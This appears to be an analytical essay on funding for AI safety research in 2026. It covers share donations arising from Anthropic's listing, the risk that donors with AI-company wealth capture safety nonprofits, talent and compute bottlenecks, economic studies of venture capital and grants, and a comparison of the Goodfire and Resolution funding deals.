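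Only one of the two, Anthropic, has listed so far. It sold its shares at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026). The price fell below $83 and then rose to 45% above it by early December, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially filed for an IPO in June. OpenAI had hoped to list in 2026 but is now working towards the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to wait for the listing to make grants and has already announced $130 million in grants.

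### How employees' shares become donations

The steps at Anthropic are clearer now that it has published its prospectus. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in a donation programme. For each share an employee pledges, Anthropic adds three if the employee is longer-serving, or one if the employee is newer. A long-serving employee who pledges 1,000 shares therefore directs 4,000 to charity, worth $332,000 at the offer price and about $481,000 when the price was 45% higher.

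Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Many will then probably use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately and pays no capital gains tax on the shares, but the money doesn't have to reach a working charity by any set date. Reich dislikes these funds because the firms that run them earn fees on whatever stays in the account. Berger is less worried because his impression is that they pay out around 20% of their assets each year.

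Two larger sums are further from being independent grants. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and its board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so a nonprofit that accepted its money would be funded by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might support traditional nonprofits or workers whom AI has harmed, and doesn't mention outside alignment research. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

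Coefficient has its own connection to Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes Moskovitz as an early investor and reports that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, though, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the AI companies' valuations. If an Anthropic model caused a serious accident, the company's share price would probably fall, and donors who hadn't yet sold their shares would have less money for the researchers best placed to investigate. This could happen even if no donor behaved badly.

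### The capture argument

Another worry is which research these donors will support. In 2026, members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible, debated an argument based on the movement's own history. Its members decided early that AI safety was one of the world's most important problems. Some of them joined Anthropic, became rich from its shares, and are now preparing to give part of that wealth to AI safety nonprofits, including some that evaluate or criticise Anthropic.

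The critic argued that a nonprofit living on Anthropic wealth would lose the ability to call for constraints on Anthropic, because it would depend on the donors it would offend. The critic did not accuse the donors of bad faith or expect them to interfere. The dependence would be a weakness even while Anthropic behaved well and the nonprofit had no criticism to make. The critic compared the arrangement to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may work and the researchers may be honest, but the institute is badly placed to announce that a drug has failed.

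Donors could also shape the field by choosing whom to fund. A donor who works at Anthropic will probably find it useful to fund groups whose tests feed into the company's safety policy, or alignment research that improves its models, but probably not a group such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development. PauseAI could then stay small for lack of donations, without anyone putting pressure on it.

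Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with one another, and some may want to fund its critics. The critic accepted this but thought a rough convergence among them would be enough to make grant funding less independent. Anthropic's staff share colleagues, sources of information and often financial advisers, and most of them own a lot of the same stock. A commenter added that hiring narrows the range of views, because people who think nobody should build frontier models mostly don't apply.

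The selection argument is the more convincing of the two, because it holds even if no nonprofit censors itself. It applies to some extent to every funder, including Coefficient, whose staff also prefer work that fits their views. But an Anthropic employee who donates 1,000 shares usually keeps others, which could lose value if a government acted on the grantee's advice.

The critic named several forces that might prevent capture. Governments have begun to fund AI safety, and so have foundations outside the movement, including Templeton, Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan. But none of those four foundations is among the 11 funders in the bulletin. The UK AI Security Institute has said it is unlikely to repeat the Alignment Project's competition in 2026, and Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

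Some of the evidence is mildly reassuring. Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so the company's money doesn't go only to opponents of regulation. But Anthropic presumably supports rules it finds acceptable, and the capture argument concerns rules it would resist. Berger also rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so an equally tough investigation of Anthropic would be a better test of independence.

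### Testing the predictions

The first of the critic's three predictions for the next five years is that money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding. If all other funders kept giving the $1.78 billion they expect to give in 2026, Anthropic's donors would have to add about $1.2 billion a year to reach 40%. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees' pledges and the company's match were worth about $76 billion at $95 a share. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would pass 40% by giving about 16% of their donations to AI safety. If they spent only Reich's 1.5%, they would fall just short even if all of it went to AI safety. The founders' shares could make the threshold much easier to reach.

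The prediction depends mainly on how quickly people give, and could easily come true. But providing a large share of the funding only creates the conditions for capture.

The second prediction is that organisations that have called for binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. Slower growth would be weak evidence of capture, since campaign groups may need less money than laboratories or may use it less well. The campaign groups also have a sympathetic funder in Tallinn, whose stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give about $30 million in 2026, less than 2% of the bulletin's total.

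The third is that METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or other non-industry money. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, so slow growth would show what that refusal costs, but not whether the evaluators that accepted such donations had changed their findings.

The critic would concede the argument if non-industry sources provided more than half of the funding and nonprofits' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The first condition could be met while Anthropic wealth still supplied 45% of the funding. The second also depends on legislators, who might ignore a fully independent nonprofit. More direct evidence would be what happened when a group that depended on Anthropic wealth published something damaging about the company and then applied for more money.

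### When a funder withdraws

A researcher can risk offending a funder who is easy to replace. If the work can sell, investors are the easiest to replace because there are so many venture firms. The company also keeps the money they have already invested. When an investor fails, as FTX did after it and its founders put $500 million into Anthropic, its creditors can normally recover money by selling the shares. Creditors of a failed grantmaker have no shares to sell, so they may ask grantees to return the money. But an investor's refusal to join a new round can deter others, and research with no market has few potential investors.

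Whether donated computing leaves researchers independent depends on what is donated. Researchers can replace cloud credits with cash, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer won't share.

How hard a grantmaker is to replace depends on how much it gave. A researcher with a $100,000 grant could try several of the funders in the bulletin. A group that lost $10 million a year would need as much as two of the smaller funders, Manifund and BlueDot Impact, together expect to give in 2026. Redwood's latest grant averages at least $35 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give in total. Only three funders besides Coefficient expect to give more than that in 2026, and one of them is the OpenAI Foundation, whose money Redwood would struggle to accept while claiming to investigate OpenAI independently.

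As nonprofits grow, they become harder to fund from sources other than Coefficient. By encouraging larger budgets, Coefficient helps its grantees do more research but also makes them more dependent on it. Multi-year grants reduce this dependence, because a group with three years of funding has time to look for another funder.

### Safeguards

Some funders let other people choose which projects to fund. Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", who choose projects independently, and it publishes every grant. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million, an average of about $26,000 each. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses regranting and panels of experts, and that it gave $34 million that year, 86% of it for AI. Regranting brings in more opinions about what deserves money, but the original donor can still stop funding it.

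Pooled funds also spread the cost. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, had over $10 million and chose its second group of projects from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its grantees depend less on any one company but still rely partly on the industry. Coefficient is becoming more of a pool too. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford's centre for the study of philanthropy, that donors other than her and Moskovitz provided over $200 million of Coefficient's grants in 2025. That was about a fifth of the total across all causes. New donors make Coefficient less dependent on one couple, but they don't give researchers rejected by its staff another place to apply. If many of the new donors work at Anthropic, their donations could create the same capture problem.

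Another option is to cap the share of funding that comes from one donor or group of donors, as METR once did when it kept donations from AI companies' employees below half of its funding. How much money a nonprofit gives up under a cap depends on who else is willing to give. If Epoch AI had refused to let any donor provide more than half of its donations, it could have accepted only as much from Coefficient as the others gave together, about $2.2 million, for a total of $4.4 million instead of $50 million. Few organisations would accept that loss, and it isn't clear that they should. A cap on donors with a stake in AI companies gives up much less while most of the money still comes from elsewhere. A nonprofit could adopt one now, before Anthropic's employees can give most of their shares.

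A grantmaker that receives AI shares can also sell them promptly and invest the proceeds more widely. Its budget would then no longer rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, although its donors would still have their own shares and opinions.

Disclosure is the least burdensome option, but it only helps if nonprofits disclose the right things. Epoch AI's list gives the date, purpose and size of almost every large gift and names the people behind three donations from donor-advised funds, but it doesn't give donors' employers. Unless nonprofits start recording how much of their money comes from people with shares in AI companies, nobody will be able to tell whether the 40% prediction has come true.

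## Whether the new money adds research or moves it

Even when researchers are completely free to publish what they find, their current funder may have added little research, because they might have done the same work with other funding. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that funder's money, so people have to estimate its additionality, the research it adds.

Suppose an alignment start-up raises $20 million and hires 20 researchers. Eight come from grant-funded nonprofits, six from the alignment teams of frontier AI companies, and six from ordinary software jobs. Only the last six are new to the field. If the nonprofits and AI companies fill none of their 14 vacancies, the field gains six researchers, at about $3.3 million each. If they fill half of them with newcomers, it gains 13, at about $1.5 million each.

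New money can also go into higher pay. Suppose a 1% rise in pay attracts *e*% more researchers. If employers raise their total payroll by a small percentage *g*, the number of researchers rises by about *g* × *e* / (1 + *e*), and pay rises by the rest. When *e* is 2, a 9% larger payroll brings 6% more researchers and 3% higher pay. When *e* is 0.5, it brings 3% more researchers and 6% higher pay. If nobody else can do the work, *e* is zero and the whole increase goes to people already doing it.

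Higher pay adds to alignment research when it persuades an engineer to stop making models more capable, but not when two nonprofits bid for the same person. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new nonprofit Resolution promises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it won't match the shares that frontier companies offer. That could draw people from frontier companies or from other nonprofits and universities.

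The value of each source of funding depends on what the field lacks. If it is short of skilled people, investors mostly pay to move them between employers. If it is short of money or compute, investors, grantmakers and compute donors can all add research by supplying what is missing.

### A shortage of experienced people

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. MATS Research concluded from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 that organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Money alone didn't solve this, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Many organisations therefore hired only people who needed little supervision.

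These were impressions from interviews, not measurements. But MATS exists to train junior researchers, so it had little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to employ them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, found a similar pattern. It expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Research managers are especially hard to find. The review warns that many of its sources are old or unreliable, and it found no systematic data on the supposed shortage of founders.

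Organisers of a February 2026 summit for leaders in the field went further, reporting broad agreement that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint. They based this on memos that attendees had written. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of 59 attendees, but the survey didn't ask about talent. Commenters also objected that the guest list favoured people with similar views.

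If senior people are the main shortage, a new organisation's effect on the field depends heavily on whom it hires. A nonprofit that loses a junior researcher can choose a replacement from hundreds of applicants, but one that loses its research lead may have to drop a project. A start-up would add more to the field by training juniors, but it has to show results before its money runs out, so it has a reason to hire people who are already productive.

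Large grants have the same effect. Resolution acknowledged at its launch that funders were already struggling to find experienced researchers to found new organisations, and that it might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring.

### Why some groups still lack money

Some organisations can't hire enough good people partly because they can't pay them enough. In its 2025 appeal for donations, METR said its central constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers. It added that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. More money would have let METR hire people who might otherwise have gone to frontier companies. The appeal predates much of the growth in Coefficient's giving, so METR's position may have improved since.

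Where a donation comes from also affects how much research it adds. A commenter on METR's appeal welcomed an earlier grant that METR and the research institute RAND won through the Audacious Project, which raises large donations for charities in many fields. Those donors would probably have spent the money on something other than AI safety. If a grantmaker that funds only AI safety had given METR the same sum, another safety group might have gone unfunded.

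In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that money was available but there were too few staff to spend it. He wrote that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled, because he could name five groups, including METR and Apollo, that could put an extra $10 million to good use.

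Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient but find other funders' money scarcer. It might have useful plans that didn't meet Coefficient's standard, or that it thought of only after its last grant. Or it might be waiting for staff to review its request.

Venture investors can help with some of these problems. They employ their own people to judge proposals, so a company that raises a venture round doesn't have to wait for a grantmaker, and grantmakers have more time for other applicants. This may be the best argument that venture investment adds research even when philanthropists have plenty of money, but it applies only to groups with something to sell.

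Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted that grantmakers were scarce. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, and thought grantmakers could easily manage 28 workers each. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number was everyone who could work in the field if someone funded them. Renewing a grant can be quick, but finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist takes far longer. The reply is convincing for new organisations, which probably add the most research, but it doesn't explain why an established group with a good record should have to wait.

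### Whether computing is scarce

The best-known evidence against a computing shortage is now several years old. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in the United States. More of them named talent than computing as important to their projects' success, and more would have spent extra funding on talent. They also abandoned projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing. But the heaviest users of computing were the most worried about getting enough.

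Two of the researchers explained the result in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They thought academics without much computing no longer felt the lack because they had already chosen subjects that didn't need it. This kind of survey can miss the effect that matters most for additionality. An alignment researcher who gave up on large experiments years ago may report no shortage, yet free computing could let that person do research that nobody is doing now.

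Many academics have little access to computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. According to the paper, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the time on national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. Donated computing probably adds less research when it goes to people who already have other ways to get computing power.

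It is less clear whether more computing leads to better research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and surveyed 229 first authors. Researchers with more GPUs tended to publish more successfully and get more citations, but successful laboratories also find it easier to get GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading language technology conferences and reached the conclusion in its title.

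None of these studies covers alignment researchers separately, and most of the evidence predates AI agents that can run experiments themselves. Compute can now do part of a researcher's job, but people still have to check the work. $10 million might buy roughly 450,000 agent-hours. If an experienced researcher needs an hour to check 20 agent-hours of work, checking all of it would take 22,500 hours, or a year's work for about a dozen people.

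Some MATS interviewees said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it. More compute could therefore make the shortage of senior people worse. Resolution hopes working on theory will reduce the checking needed, because a proof can rule out a wrong answer more reliably than many experiments can. But its proofs will rest on simplified assumptions, so its researchers will still have to test the results.

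### How quickly the money arrives

Money that arrives late usually adds less research. Coefficient points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than the same sum in two years. Coefficient has recently become much faster at approving grants. In 2026 it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant is also a good example of money adding research, since most of those mathematicians would otherwise have worked on something else.

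Luthien, by contrast, cited slow grant cycles as one reason it became a company. Both accounts can be accurate, because a grantmaker with limited time has good reason to deal with large grants first. If every investigation takes 40 hours, a $10 million grant works out to $250,000 per hour of staff time, and a $25,000 grant to $625. Well-known researchers with large plans can get an answer in days, while a newcomer who needs six months' salary may wait much longer.

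Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, writes that AI safety is about to receive billions of dollars without the staff or speed to spend them well, especially on smaller projects. His group is building a public database of projects that need money, and is testing it with a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) is an appeal to individual donors to fund early projects now instead of waiting for the large sums expected from AI companies' shares.

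But a funder who moves quickly is more likely to miss that a project would have gone ahead anyway. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker, said in June 2026 that as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

There seem to be no published figures on how long alignment start-ups take to raise money, so the claim that investors are faster on average is a guess. Small investments on standard terms can be quick. But Coefficient has recently decided on large sums for well-known founders so quickly that investors could not be much faster.

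### What economists have found about venture capital

Economists have studied for decades whether funding in other industries produces research that would not have happened otherwise. Their main difficulty is that investors go where good inventions are already likely, so the industries with the most venture capital may also have many patents only because investors choose well.

Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, studied 20 American industries over three decades and used a 1979 rule change to separate the effect of venture investment from that of an industry's prospects. The US Labor Department had freed pension funds to invest heavily in venture capital, as Fox (1999) explains in *Venture Capital Spurs Innovation*. Investment then rose sharply for a reason that had little to do with any industry's prospects, so a later rise in patents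 was more likely to be the result of the investment.

Kortum and Lerner estimated that venture capital may have produced 8% of industrial innovations between 1983 and 1992, although it averaged less than 3% of what companies spent on research and development. By their estimate, a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research spending. Fox's summary of an earlier version of the study gives 15%, which suggests that the estimate depends a lot on the method. Kortum and Lerner also compared 530 companies in one Massachusetts county and found that other inventors cited the patents of venture-backed companies more often.

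This is good evidence that venture capital can create inventions as well as find them. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because a patent lets its owner stop others from using a result, while much alignment research is valuable only if every developer uses it. The study also compares venture capital with spending inside established companies, not with grants. Lerner and Nanda later warned in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* that only a very narrow band of technologies fits what venture funds require, and that a fairly small number of investors influence where a large share of the money goes.

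### What economists have found about grants

Grants can also fail to add research, for example when they pay for projects that private investors would have funded. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, tested this with applications from 7,436 small firms to the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, so firms just above and just below the cutoff were much alike, except that some had received a grant.

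Winning a first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. At that rate, 100 grants would cost $15 million and lead about nine firms to raise venture capital that otherwise wouldn't have, or about $1.7 million per additional firm. According to the National Academies, the published version of the study found that a first grant also increased patents, weighted by how often others cited them, by at least 30%.

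Firms used the money to show that their technology worked. Howell concluded that investors weren't treating the grant as a sign of quality, since the officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would do well. The grant's effect was largest for the youngest firms and in years when venture capital was scarce.

The same programme also offered first-round winners a second grant of $1 million, which had almost no measurable effect. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell explains that almost 40% of the winners never applied for it, disproportionately those that had already found investors. Among larger firms that won many awards, grants seemed to replace private investment.

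These results support Hobbhahn's proposal that funders pay for six months of exploration before a team decides whether to become a company. They also count somewhat against concentrating money on established groups. But Coefficient is limited more by staff time than by money, and 100 small grants take much more staff time than one large one. Regranting programmes such as Manifund's can make small grants without using Coefficient's staff. The comparison with energy is also limited, because Howell measured success by patents, revenue and venture capital, which would not show whether a theorem about alignment was useful.

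Changing who pays for research can also affect who can use the results. Howell and four colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. The researchers became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but they published less and were about half as likely to found a high-technology start-up. This is probably because some of them turned to funding from private companies, which have more reason than the government to keep control of the results. If something similar happened in alignment, other people could have less research to build on even if the number of researchers stayed the same.

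The terms of a grant matter as well. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, supports scientists for five years at a time, usually renews at least once, and lets them change direction. If it decides to drop them, it keeps funding them for two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, pays for specified projects for three to five years and forgives failure less easily.

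The researchers compared the institute's scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had written before, which suggests they were taking more risks. Some of the difference may come from the institute's money and prestige, or from its skill in choosing people.

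Mario Capecchi's career shows how much the freedom to choose projects can matter. NIH reviewers advised him in 1980 to drop one of three proposed projects because they thought it would almost certainly fail. He put most of his grant into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

Alignment theory is more like this kind of research than like testing a solar panel. A grantmaker would probably add more by funding a theorist for five years and tolerating early failure than by paying for a series of one-year projects. Coefficient's light supervision fits that advice, but the one- or two-year grants it preferred for new AI governance projects do not. A start-up that must raise money every year or two faces a similar problem, although Azoulay and colleagues cite a study in which companies with more patient investors were more innovative.

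### Goodfire and Resolution

Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, and Resolution announced its $160 million grant five months later. Most of Goodfire's money was probably new to alignment, because investors such as B Capital, Lightspeed and Salesforce Ventures would otherwise have backed other technology companies. Not all of it will pay for alignment, since Goodfire also uses its methods to make discoveries in biology. The company says it recruited from frontier AI companies and leading research universities, and that some of its staff left nonprofits they had founded. The investment therefore moved some people who already worked on interpretability or safety, though many of them have more computing power and colleagues at Goodfire than they had before.

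Resolution's money came from the field's largest grantmaker, which might otherwise have spent it on other safety work or, because it was short of staff, left it unspent for another year. Resolution's founders were already doing similar research in their previous jobs. The grant most clearly adds scale, computing for automated research, and the engineers and mathematicians whom Resolution can attract from outside the field. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and how much research the grant adds will depend largely on how many of them are new to alignment.

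Goodfire's investors brought more new money into the field than Coefficient did, but Coefficient funded work that few others would have supported at that scale. The two arrangements differ in what each funder can expect and what the researchers can do.

| | Goodfire, $150 million | Resolution, $160 million |
|---|---|---|
| What the payer received | Shares, equal to 12% of the company if the $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money | No shares and no right to repayment |
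| Conditions | Detailed terms aren't public, but venture funds need a very profitable sale or stock market listing | $108 million as a base, and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs |
| Control | Directors, who must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests | Geoffrey Irving and a few research directors, who have wide freedom in their own areas; Coefficient can decline to renew |
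| Openness | Publishes some research and withholds some, for both commercial and safety reasons | Publishes quickly by default, after checking whether a result could help people do harm |
| What it can study | The inner workings of models, through work for customers and some basic research | Alignment theory and small or medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs |
| If it fails | Investors may recover some money by selling the company, and the buyer could keep its unpublished methods private | Coefficient has nothing to sell, but anyone can use the results that Resolution has published |
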